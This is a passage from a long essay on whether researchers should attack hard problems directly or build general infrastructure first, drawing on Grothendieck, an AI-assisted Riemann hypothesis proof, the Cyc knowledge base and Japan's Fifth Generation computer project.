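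Grothendieck is an awkward example for this argument. He compared a theorem to a nut that can be cracked with a hammer and chisel or soaked until it opens by hand, and he preferred soaking. *The Generalist* (2014), an essay about him, argues that he used the Weil conjectures mainly to test a philosophy of mathematics. His plan for proving the rule about sizes depended on further "standard conjectures", which were still unproved decades later, according to *Towards a fractal cohomology* (2017). The textbook chapter *The Weil conjectures and examples* notes that this approach never bore fruit and calls Deligne's successful approach more ad hoc. Serre later asked Grothendieck in a letter whether he had come to see that his method was powerless against this kind of question. The general theory got most of the way to a proof, but finishing it took someone who cared more about the problem than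 about the theory. Serre had supplied some of that attention to the problem all along, and Grothendieck credited him with the origin of most of his own ideas between 1955 and 1970.

It is also a single success picked in hindsight. Daniel noted that some of the key steps were known from the start, which is not true of most hard problems. Squaring the circle still counts against a strict rule, because nobody could have asked for the right tool before understanding the problem quite differently. But Shlegeris doesn't defend a strict rule. He clarified that researchers only need a story that persuades themselves, and that following a hunch is fine. That makes his advice easier to accept, but a funder could hardly use it to reject a proposal.

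### Substitutes, borrowed tools and dangerous failures

Researchers who work directly on a problem usually need something to measure, and they can end up raising their score on that measure instead of solving the problem. Wentworth's charge that the alignment field drifts towards easy questions is partly about this. Chess researchers did not have this worry because beating the champion was the goal. In alignment, a model that does better on today's honesty tests may be no closer to being safe when it is far more capable. Shlegeris complains that people working on limited techniques slide between calling them useful and suggesting that they might be sufficient. Advocates of direct work can fairly answer that infrastructure builders also use substitute measures, such as the number of entries in a knowledge base, which are usually further from the target. This answer is good when the available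 test resembles the target problem, as it does for the interpretability researchers who now look for uses on current models, but weak when nobody can say whether the test resembles the problem.

Another reply is that Sutton's general methods also needed plenty of infrastructure. The roboticist Brooks made this case in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and that people also choose the training data, write the labels and design special chips. In his view, human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, and a fair comparison would count all the work and resources each approach requires. This argument has held up better than his prediction that slowing progress in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical, since developers have gone on to train vastly larger systems with great success.

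Much of this infrastructure was cheap for AI researchers because someone else had paid for it. Graphics chips, for example, were developed for the video game market. A researcher who borrows a tool like that has an F close to zero. But advocates of direct work have to admit that people deliberately built labelled datasets such as ImageNet ahead of time.

The Riemann hypothesis now offers some evidence for both sides. In 2020 Daniel and Kaufman both used it as an example of a problem nobody should attack directly. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, working with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent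 checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The direct attack succeeded 167 years after the hypothesis was posed, but it used a general AI model and a proof checker, neither of which was built for this problem.

The most serious objection to direct work is that it relies on trial and error. A lost chess match does no harm, nor does a mistaken proof if someone catches it, but the first serious failure of a very capable AI system might be irreversible. Shlegeris's answer is to practise on weaker systems and hand over to slightly superhuman ones, which he says assumes that AI develops fairly gradually. He also accepts that some flaws may appear only in powerful systems. If Soares is right about a sudden transition, those are the flaws that matter, and practice on weaker systems would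 miss them. But if the important failures show up early in milder forms, researchers will learn more about them from working models than from theory.

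## Cyc: does a foundation have to be complete before it is useful?

The builders of Cyc expected most of its value to come late. People would enter common-sense knowledge by hand for about ten years, and the system would begin to learn quickly by itself only after that. If that was right, disappointing results in the early years were no reason to stop. The plan also left funders with little to judge the project by in those years, unless the unfinished system could already do something useful.

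### The plan

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. The plan was for people to code knowledge by hand until Cyc could learn by reading, with people helping it through difficult passages, and finally by doing experiments. Lenat compared the hand-coding to priming a pump, which means pouring in a little water so that the pump can draw up the rest.

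To start the hand-coding, Lenat and colleagues picked about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, each of a different kind. (Lions and tigers were the same kind, but cheese and cheesemaking were not.) They took each article through the same steps:

1. Write the stated facts in Cyc's language.
2. Move each fact up to the most general concept for which it holds.
3. Add the facts that the author assumed every reader knew.
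4. Add whatever the reader needs to get from one sentence to the next.
5. Ask questions that a reader could answer, and repair whatever Cyc gets wrong.

The first article was about coke, the fuel, which the encyclopedia describes as hard, grey and porous. Coke is hard compared with other solid fuels but not with diamond, so the team had to record the comparison. Then they wrote down what the article leaves out, such as that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that people make coke from coal only because they value it more than the coal. When they came to irrigation, most of what they had written turned out to be true of transporting anything, so they moved it to the general concept of transporting, and rain then took very little work.

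From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people were to add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. Someone entering Britannia metal, for example, would start from the entry for pewter. At a paragraph per person per day, this came to about 150 person-years.

The team also predicted how much easier the work would get. In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would settle at about 0.1 per article. This was a good prediction because anyone with access to the records could have checked within a few years whether it had failed.

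Cyc's developers also set out what they would do if each part of the plan went wrong. If encoding one article of every kind was still out of reach after a few years, they would rethink the entire project. They were much less strict about whether the knowledge was useful than about whether people could enter it. They meant to connect Cyc to other AI programs and see whether those programs improved. If the programs didn't improve, Cyc might not have passed the "knee of the curve" yet, or people might have to write the programs inside Cyc.

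### A fact and an inference

Cyc's later language, CycL, writes each statement as a list in brackets. Here are two facts and a rule, slightly simplified:

```
(#$isa #$Wellington #$MaleHuman)
(#$genls #$MaleHuman #$Human)
(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$Mortal ?X))
```

The first line means that Wellington is a male human, and the second that all male humans are humans. The third is a rule that anything human is mortal, where `?X` stands for any individual. If a user asks whether Wellington is mortal, the program can work backwards from the question. He is mortal if he is human, by the rule, and he is human if he is a male human, by the second line. The first line states that he is a male human, so the program can answer yes, although nobody entered the fact that Wellington is mortal.

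Most common sense is harder than this. One of the team's test cases was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To infer this, Cyc needs to contain the facts that people react only to events they know about, that they have to be alive to hear of them, and that news of a famous person's death spreads, especially to old enemies. The team then asked why anyone would pass on such news, and ended up drawing a tree of human motives. Every common-sense fact depends on others in this way, and it is hard to say where to stop adding them.

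Most such facts also have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The team therefore treated most statements as true by default and sorted them into contexts, each with its own assumptions. This let Cyc hold one rule for ordinary life and a contrary one for the operating theatre.

In 1985 Cyc's developers wrongly assumed that AI researchers already understood well enough how to represent knowledge, and that somebody just had to do the work. Their first language stored each concept as a form with slots to fill in, which suits "coke is grey" but not "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or a statement about what one government believes another wanted. Around 1990 they moved to a much richer language based on formal logic and entered their knowledge again. Reasoning in such a rich language is slow, so they also wrote special-purpose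 reasoning programs, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general one was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and in 2010 they switched it off for good.

### Forecasts and outcomes

By 1995 Lenat and colleagues had spent a person-century on Cyc and entered about a million statements, or *assertions*, by hand. They thought they were approaching the point where the system could start to learn from text. Lenat made similar forecasts before and after.

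| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | People encode some 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993. | The team turned from what articles say to what they leave out, and changed languages around 1990. |
| 1990 | In a midterm report, the project is on schedule, with the pump primed by 1995. | In 1995 people were still typing in the knowledge. |
| 1995 | Hopes are very high for language understanding and machine learning within ten years. | In 2006 a program that turned English into CycL got about half its sentences right. |
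| 2001 | With help from the public, Cyc reaches 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007, and by 2011 has learned everything people collectively know. | Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015. |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially done, and most of what remains is specialist knowledge. | In 2023 people still checked every new entry by hand. |

The 2016 statement is less absurd than it looks, because Lenat meant that the general layer was ready for customers to build on. He was explaining to *MIT Technology Review* why he was now selling Cyc more widely. But under the original plan, Cyc would be finished only when it no longer needed people to supply it with knowledge.

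Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge this would take also rose, from under a million entries in the 1980s to about 10 million facts in 1991. Entries and facts aren't quite the same units, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Cyc later passed the 1991 figure, which was supposed to be enough for it to read for itself. An article by Lenat in Cognitive World puts its size at 15 million pieces of knowledge.

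Cyc may have read badly because it still didn't have enough common sense. Lenat had always argued that a program needs common sense to understand text. To translate "the box is in the pen", for example, it has to know that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Another possibility is that turning loose, ambiguous English into exact logic was a separate problem, which adding more assertions would not solve. I find the second explanation more likely, because the number of assertions grew roughly thirtyfold after the early 1990s without a comparable improvement in how well Cyc read.

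### What an assertion cost

Lenat set up Cycorp to continue the project when the MCC consortium wound down in the mid-1990s. By 2022, according to figures he and the company had released over the years, Cyc contained about 30 million assertions and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the labour and, before adjusting for inflation, four times the money he had estimated in the 1980s.

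The cost per assertion fell sharply. By about 2002 the project had spent $60 million and had roughly 1.5 million assertions, or $40 each. The next 28.5 million cost about $140 million, or $5 each. One would expect a fall like this if Cyc had begun to learn.

But people had also moved on to easier material, which would lower the cost too. The team once estimated that a common-sense rule took about 80 minutes to add, including testing. In the 2000s Cycorp built a database of terrorist groups and attacks, and an analyst with a little training could add up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms. Much of the later growth probably came from customers' projects, and a bank's written rules are far easier to formalise than everyday knowledge about fruit. Better tools and practice would also have lowered the cost, as they do in most kinds of production. Some of the early money also paid for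 languages and reasoning programs that the team could reuse for later entries.

Assertions also vary in how much knowledge they contain. In 1995 Lenat and colleagues called the exact count a red herring. Cyc represented about a thousand occupations. One general rule that people in one occupation are rarely in another, plus a thousand facts such as "surgeons are doctors", expressed the same knowledge as a million separate statements like "surgeons are rarely masons". A team that entered the million statements instead would have a much lower cost per assertion, but its system would contain no more knowledge.

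A better measure would hold the material constant. Every few years, Cycorp could have taken similar passages of text and recorded how many minutes people spent on each and how many of Cyc's suggestions they accepted unchanged. The 1985 prediction about new entries per article used this kind of measure, but it stopped being useful when the team stopped working through the encyclopedia.

### How much a new project could reuse

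Even if Cyc never learned to read, it could still have been useful by saving other people work. DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1996 to 2000, aimed to show that people could build very large knowledge bases quickly and use them to answer questions. It also gave researchers a chance to measure how much Cyc helped. They took a new application built on an ontology derived from Cyc and counted how many of the application's constants, the names for things and relations, came from the ontology. The share was 22% in structural statements, which place things in categories, and 29% in rules.

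The builders found some vocabulary they could use but had to supply most of it themselves. The figures don't measure how much time the reuse saved. A borrowed constant may stand for a difficult idea that took Cyc's team weeks to get right, or for something the builders could have defined in a minute. Finding it may also have taken longer than writing their own. Measuring the time saved would require a second team to do the same job without the ontology. The figures also count vocabulary, so they are weak evidence about the common-sense rules that were Lenat's main reason for building Cyc.

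Lenat gave a figure much more favourable to Cyc. Cycorp worked with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, on a system that let doctors search for groups of patients by typing questions in near-ordinary English. He said in 2019 that the system had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were ones it already had. Both figures could be right, because the DARPA figure measures what people had to write, while Lenat's measures what the program used afterwards. A program may use a fact thousands of times, such as that an operation is an event, even though a simpler program might manage without it.

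This reflects a familiar trade-off between usability and reusability in building shared knowledge. Cyc's most general concept, `#$Thing`, applies to everything but saves no work. A rule for calculating the acidity of a solution is useful immediately, but only to chemists. The knowledge most likely to be worth the effort lies somewhere between, and people have to find it first. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new entry.

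### The chemistry exam

The Halo pilot came closer to the comparison that the DARPA study lacked. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could teach science and help researchers. To find out how good existing knowledge-based systems were, it first privately set a test hard enough to expose their weaknesses.

Three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Cycorp drew on Cyc. A team led by SRI International, a research institute in California, had a smaller library of general concepts. Ontoprise, a German company, started from scratch. Vulcan then sealed the systems on identical computers and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages, and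 a committee checked that nobody had added extra information. Three chemistry professors gave every answer two marks, one for correctness and one for the explanation.

| Part of the exam | Marks for correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%, Cycorp a little over 50% |
| Detailed answers, mainly calculations | 80 | Cycorp slightly ahead, with no team above 60% |
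| Free-form answers | 38 | SRI clearly ahead, with no team above 45% |
| Whole exam | 168 | SRI slightly ahead of Ontoprise, and Ontoprise slightly ahead of Cycorp |

All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most markers gave each system more than 40% for correctness, roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, where the average student gets 2.82. Marks for explanations were lower, and Cycorp's explanations were the hardest to follow. Some ran to more than 16 pages because Cyc could put every step of its reasoning into English and included far too many steps.

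Cyc should have done especially well on the free-form questions, which the organisers had written to go a little beyond the textbook and some of which required limited common sense. Cycorp's knowledge base for the exam was about a hundred times the size of either rival's, and the organisers were surprised that Cycorp did not do better. They found no measurable advantage from the extra knowledge, and it slowed the system down. After all three teams had improved their programs, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes to complete the exam, SRI's took 30 minutes and Cycorp's took about 27 hours.

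Cycorp has some good excuses for its result. On multiple-choice questions, its program first looked for an answer it could prove and otherwise tried to rule out the wrong ones. Sometimes more than one answer remained, which earned no marks. The other teams avoided this problem by choosing a method for each question in advance. SRI had four chemists helping to encode the material, while Cycorp relied on its own engineers. The markers liked short explanations, which counted against Cycorp. Vulcan had also picked chemistry partly because the chosen chapters were self-contained, so the test was poorly suited to showing the value of a store of everyday knowledge.

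Some of the failures were not caused by a lack of knowledge. One question required the systems to state the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. All three teams had encoded relevant knowledge, but all three systems failed because none had a method for working out such a difference. This counts against Lenat's long-held view that knowledge was nearly all that intelligence required.

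The excuses make it unfair to conclude that Cyc was worse than its rivals, but they don't explain why a team starting from nothing could match it. The organisers put the cost at roughly $10,000 a page for each team, so Cyc produced no saving that could be seen at that level of precision. In the break-even rule, this means c − c′ was close to zero, and no number of similar jobs would have repaid the cost of building Cyc. A test with much more everyday reasoning might have gone differently. But Cycorp's own engineers could not turn their head start into better marks in four months, and outsiders would presumably have found it harder.

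### What outsiders could see and use

For a while, outsiders had their own version of Cyc. Soon after Lenat's 2001 forecast, Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free subset that was mainly Cyc's general vocabulary. Lenat hoped the public would add knowledge much faster than his staff could, and planned to release the rest over time, keeping the free version two years or more behind the full system. A larger version, ResearchCyc, was available for research.

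Lenat never attracted as many public contributors as he needed. Cycorp released the last version of OpenCyc in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people had come to confuse the fragment with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Cycorp had also taken down most of its public documentation in the mid-2010s, as it turned to commercial work. Withdrawing public access may have made sense for the business, but it meant abandoning the fastest way Lenat had ever proposed to expand the knowledge base.

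It also made the bet very hard to judge. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to Lenat's kind of AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Davis later suggested that Cycorp choose any task and show Cyc doing it impressively. A company with a weak system would have reason to avoid such a test, but so would a company protecting its trade secrets, so the lack of published results is only mild evidence of failure.

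### The case for Cyc

Cycorp has survived, unlike most AI companies of the 1980s. Lenat described it as profitable, free of debt and almost entirely owned by its employees. Its customers have included drug companies, banks and US government agencies, which mostly paid for help combining or searching databases, or automating specialist judgement. Cyc was therefore useful long before it was complete, and at least some customers found it worth the price.

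It is less clear that they were paying for common sense. Some former employees have written anonymously online that much of the work on customer projects went into hand-written solutions for each job, and that ordinary software might have done as well. Other people may remember it differently, but these accounts fit the Halo result. The paying work also pulled the company away from its goal. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

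Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) makes a different case, that Cyc can do what machine learning cannot. It describes "tens of millions" of rules, and argues that machine learning needs large amounts of data, finds correlations instead of causes and can't explain its results. The point about explanation has some force. Cyc can list the statements behind a conclusion, and someone can then check or correct each of them. (The Halo markers would add that the list has to be short enough to read.)

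Lenat's last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, the year Lenat died, proposes combining the two approaches. Language models are fluent but sometimes make things up, and Cyc could check their answers against explicit knowledge. Cyc could also generate large numbers of true statements for training the models. The models could translate English into CycL and draft new entries for people to approve. Lenat and Marcus thought language models were already often better than Cyc at understanding ordinary language.

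The proposal is sensible and would give Cyc's knowledge a use nobody had in mind in 1984. It also reverses the original plan, since a system trained on text would now do the reading that Cyc's hand-coded knowledge was meant to make possible. Whether the combination works depends on two things that Lenat and Marcus did not measure. The model has to translate its answer into CycL correctly, or Cyc will check the wrong claim. Cyc also has to contain enough knowledge about the subject to catch mistakes that a cheaper check, such as a search or a second model, would miss.

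Cycorp was still advertising Cyc in 2025, nine years after Lenat called it done. But the company had published no results on the standard public tests of AI systems, and there was no public sign that Cyc had begun to learn by reading on its own.

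## The Fifth Generation project: what if the rest of the field moves faster?

MCC, the consortium where Lenat started Cyc, was an American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to develop a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Unlike Cyc's builders, ICOT's engineers delivered nearly everything they had promised. But within two years of finishing, they had moved their main software to ordinary workstations and found that their special hardware made little difference to the speed of a single processor.

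### One language in the middle

A committee chose the goals between 1979 and 1981, in well over a hundred meetings. Engineers had counted earlier computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to ever denser chips. Fifth-generation machines were meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners called the target problem knowledge information processing, and ICOT's director, Fuchi (1987), considered machine translation a typical case in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*. The hardware goal was more definite. It was a prototype with about 1,000 processors, making between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, according to the Japanese computer scientist Koichi Furukawa, whose account Kahaner (1993) relays in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

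It was not obvious how to run knowledge-based programs on a thousand processors at once. In a lecture, Ueda (2018), *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"), Kazunori Ueda, who designed the core of the project's main language, describes a big gap between the applications and the hardware, with a vast number of possible designs in between. The planners chose logic programming as their working hypothesis and worked from there towards both the applications and the hardware. Programmers would write everything in one logic-based language, and engineers would build machines to run it.

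A logic program is a list of facts and rules. Here is one in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
citizen(aiko).
adult(aiko).
can_vote(X) :- citizen(X), adult(X).
```

The first two lines are facts about Aiko. The third is a rule that anyone can vote if they are a citizen and an adult (`:-` means "if" and the comma means "and"). To work out whether Aiko can vote, the computer replaces the question with two smaller ones and looks up each answer. Neither answer affects the other, so two processors could work on them at once. If another rule let some non-citizens vote, a third processor could try that rule at the same time. In a conventional program, each instruction may change a value that the next one needs, so the order matters much more. One *logical inference* is roughly one use of a rule to replace a question with the rule's conditions.

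Working in parallel gets harder if the question is who can vote, because the search must find people who are both citizens and adults. Two processors searching separately could produce long lists with few names in common. Prolog avoids this by working from left to right. It finds a citizen, checks whether that person is an adult, and looks for another citizen if not. This is reliable, but the steps run in sequence again.

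Ueda's *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (1989) compares two ways round this. The system can look for independent steps in ordinary logic programs, or programmers can specify which processes should run and how they communicate. ICOT chose the second. Its language, KL1, grew out of Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), a small language Ueda designed in December 1984. Every rule has a *guard*, a test that decides whether the rule applies. Once a guard succeeds, the program commits to that rule and never tries the others. Chikayama and Fujise (1998) explain that each step waits automatically until its data arrive and that a variable can receive a value only once. The order of the steps therefore usually doesn't affect the result, and parallel programs become much easier to write.

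Kernel Language 1 (KL1) suited the parallel hardware better than Prolog did, but it suited the applications less well because it lacked Prolog's automatic search for alternative answers, which is very useful for reasoning with knowledge. ICOT's researchers had written much of their early work on human language for Prolog, and they could not make good use of it after the switch. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the word "kernel" reflected a wish to recover the search eventually, but KL1 kept its basic character to the end.

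### What the money built

ICOT divided the work into three stages. The budgets below are rounded figures from Furukawa's account.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | ¥8 billion | Basic technologies |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | ¥22 billion | Small and medium-sized subsystems |
| Final | 1989–92 | ¥24.6 billion | A complete prototype, with a year added for evaluation |

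Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and says the project employed around 100 young engineers. Most were on loan from Japanese computer manufacturers.

They first built a workstation for one user, the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), and then the Parallel Inference Machines (PIM). The speeds in the table are in logical inferences per second. The first four come from Ueda's lecture and the last from ICOT's demonstration sheet *What is PIM?*

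| Machine | Date | Processors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million |
| PIM/p | 1992 | 512 | about 250 million |

The Multi-PSI contained 64 PSI-II processors but ran only about 15 times as fast as a single PSI-II. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the PSI-II ran a sequential language and the Multi-PSI ran KL1. The PIM/p figure is ICOT's estimate for a full-size machine, based on the speed of one processor joining two lists, a very simple task. In a retrospective abstract, Feigenbaum and colleagues give 150 million for the project's hardware and software together. All these 1992 figures fall within the planned range, near the bottom.

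ICOT also built three other PIM models, with different processors and connections. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists two with 16 processors and one with up to 256. ICOT's programmers wrote an operating system, a database system, a theorem prover and demonstration programs to run on the machines, for tasks such as legal reasoning and genetic data analysis.

### How a speed advantage disappears

Suppose engineers design a special machine that runs logic programs ten times as fast as today's ordinary processors. They need four years to build it, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months. Suppose also that someone else writes a better compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) that makes logic programs run four times as fast on ordinary processors.

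| Years from the start | Special machine | Ordinary processor | Ordinary processor with the better compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (not built) | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | (not built) | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | (not built) | 4 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 64 |

Without the compiler, the special machine is ahead for about a year after delivery. With it, the ordinary processor overtakes the design after two years, when the special machine is only half built. Under these assumptions, an A-fold advantage lasts 1.5 × log₂(A) years, so a twofold advantage lasts 18 months and a hundredfold one about ten years. In the earlier obsolescence formula, the timing of this risk is predictable, so designers can calculate it before they start.

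ICOT could keep up as long as it kept redesigning its processors. PSI-II, which came three years after PSI-I, was about nine times as fast, and Furukawa estimated that the speed of ICOT's sequential processors doubled every 18 months over the long run. But ICOT had to pay for each new design out of a fixed public budget, while the makers of ordinary processors could fund theirs from sales to every kind of customer. Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, concedes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that trying to leapfrog processors that were improving every year could be called naive.

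The special hardware also offered less than the tenfold advantage in the example. *Special- or General-Purpose Hardware for Prolog* (1986) estimated that a dedicated add-on processor would double the Prolog speed of SPUR, a general-purpose design. By the rule above, that is an 18-month lead.

Compilers improved too. Van Roy (1993), in a history of Prolog implementation, credits researchers at IBM Japan with first showing, in 1986, that fast Prolog did not need special hardware. They broke Prolog programs into simple instructions and passed them through an ordinary optimising compiler. With some hints from the programmer, several small programs ran four times as fast. Around 1988 Peter Van Roy and Andrew Taylor independently began building full systems that went further, and both systems vastly outperformed existing ones. Van Roy (1995) wrote that work on Prolog hardware had died down since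 1990 because compilers and ordinary machines had improved so quickly.

The most direct test came from ICOT itself. In a two-year follow-on project (¥2.8 billion, according to Ueda's lecture), ICOT wrote KLIC, a version of KL1 that translates programs into the common language C and so runs on almost any computer. *Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994) reports that when the team ran the sequential core of KLIC on one of the PIM machines, it was on average about as fast as the original system, even though it didn't use the machine's special hardware features and the original did. The team had not expected this.

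The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original system, which carried the overhead of being ready for parallel work, while KLIC did not. The original system's pointers (the stored addresses of data) were also twice as long, so it used fast memory less efficiently. The team had spent years building the hardware, and although the experiment does not show that it was useless, its benefit was too small to make up for a few ordinary design choices in the software.

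Parallelism was a much more durable advantage. If 512 processors do 512 times the work of one, a single ordinary processor needs nine doublings to catch up, which takes more than 13 years. ICOT got speed-ups close to this ideal on some programs, but nobody needed special processors to get them, since other companies were already selling parallel computers by 1992. ICOT had built its machines around both a good bet on parallelism and a poor one on processors designed for a single language, so it could not separate the two.

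### Few programs needed the special machines

Users may still choose a slower machine if it does something they need and cannot get elsewhere. ICOT's machines were good at running many small reasoning steps at once, each waiting for data from others. The comparison with KLIC gives a rough idea of how much the applications needed this. The original system was much better than KLIC at pausing a step until its data arrived, but only a few application programs paused steps often.

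The applications were also mostly demonstrations. Feigenbaum and colleagues conclude that the Japanese manufacturers became disenchanted because they lacked a steady supply of programs that customers found useful, and because the language was outside the mainstream. Ehud Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose work had influenced KL1, thought part of the problem was who wrote the programs. He argued that people who need an application should develop it where they need it. He wrote that ICOT's programs were enough to show the practicality of the approach "but not its conclusive superiority". Work on the programs had also started late, because it had to wait for the machines and the basic software.

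Outsiders could not easily fill the gap. KL1 was the only high-level language on the PIM machines, so nobody could reuse programs written in other languages, and the operating system was unfamiliar. ICOT made about 100 copies of PSI-I, 300 of PSI-II and six of the Multi-PSI. In 1992 MITI made the software free, but the large programs still needed one of ICOT's own machines. A version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was fine for learning the language but too slow and limited for serious use.

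*Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), a hostile account, traces the trouble to logic programming itself. It argues that ICOT underestimated the rival Actor model, in which independent processes send each other messages directly. It also describes tasks that were difficult in KL1-style languages, such as letting several processes read and write the same data. The paper favours the Actor model throughout. The difficulties cannot have been fatal, since ICOT wrote a complete operating system in KL1. The language's unfamiliarity and lack of search seem to have mattered more to application programmers.

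### The evaluators of 1992

In June 1992 ICOT invited leading foreign researchers to judge the project at a workshop. Many were longtime supporters of logic programming, and they wanted MITI to keep ICOT open. Shapiro, one of them, described the event as "a well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room, though he added that the group's uniform opinions might even be sensible.

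Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician who had known the project's leaders since 1979, gave the most favourable verdict. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) calls the project an outstanding success, while admitting that readers might think him biased. He was impressed that the project used one logical language for everything from the hardware to the knowledge base, and that ICOT had written so much parallel software in about two and a half years. He took this as proof that logic makes software production faster "by orders of magnitude". The evidence is weak because no other team wrote the same programs in another language.

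Bibel acknowledged that an economist would have to call the project a total failure for now, since its economic impact was probably close to zero. He preferred to ask how the world differed from one in which nobody had undertaken the project. He also conceded that general-purpose machines could overtake a special-purpose one before it was ready, but he expected machines built for logic programming to become crucial in the end. That hasn't happened, and the specialised chips that did become crucial to AI are used for the arithmetic in neural networks.

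Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundstrom of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science also admired the project, and their account is much more useful to anyone planning another. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, they report that ICOT had written most of its software for proprietary hardware, which "effectively prevented other researchers from sharing the results". ICOT lent out some machines, but the borrowers did not use them effectively. ICOT therefore missed early criticism from outside users, and its work on knowledge representation remained largely untested by anyone else.

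They also thought the fixed ten-year plan had done harm. In 1982 researchers worldwide were building dedicated AI machines, so ICOT's choice was reasonable. The shift towards general-purpose hardware was clear from 1985, but ICOT did not adjust, and it spent most of its last four years building prototypes of technology it had already worked out. Haridi and Sundstrom would have made each stage's funding depend on progress in the previous one, and set new goals each time. Bibel, by contrast, considered the unchanging long-range goals one of the project's great virtues. Haridi and Sundstrom had the better case on the hardware. ICOT had spent about 15% of its budget by the end of the initial stage, and within another two years IBM Japan had published a reason to doubt that the special processors were necessary.

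Sten-Åke Tärnlund took a position between these two in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. He thought that building machines and buying them were both defensible, and that Japan's strength in hardware made it an excellent place to build them.

### What was the project for?

Newspapers had already presented the project as an attempt to beat America. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that Japan had spent $400 million on the project without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that the country's computer industry wanted (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Fuchi told the paper that people had once called the project reckless and were now criticising it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

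Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject this standard altogether, arguing that stronger industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". In their view, MITI was paying for basic research that would benefit the international community, and it succeeded. They add that, unusually, the research that grew out of the project continued without government money.

Early statements are better evidence of a project's aims, because people are tempted to remember a more modest aim after a disappointing result. At the workshop, Shapiro read out what he had written in 1982, when he visited ICOT. He had recorded two goals. One was to do original research, with results open to the world, that would refute the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas. The other was to develop integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". Furukawa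 likewise describes the planners moving from catching up with foreign industry towards making scientific contributions.

So Nakamura and Shibuya are right that basic research was not an excuse invented afterwards, but "never" seems too strong. A system for the major applications of the 1990s needs people who want to use it, and MITI staffed ICOT with engineers from the companies that would have sold it. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* says that MITI started the project to boost Japan's computer industry.

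MITI could pursue both aims, but they conflicted. Haridi and Sundstrom point out that good science requires keeping experienced people, while companies benefit when those people return with their skills. Science also gains from openness, which companies avoid for competitive reasons. ICOT compromised on both. It kept most of its key staff and let others leave after their terms, and it published freely, but its software ran only on its own machines.

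The strongest argument for the project that does not depend on its technology is that it trained people. Engineers from rival companies worked together, used email and met foreign researchers, all of which were rare in Japanese firms in the early 1980s. Tick noticed an unusually high number of doctorates and several moves to university posts, but called these opinions unsubstantiated. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, credits the temporary institute with spreading knowledge in a country where researchers seldom changed jobs, but doubts that the project can be a model for later ones. Training would have been a good reason to found an institute, but it does not explain why the institute had to build its own processors.

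### What lasted, and what else the money could have bought

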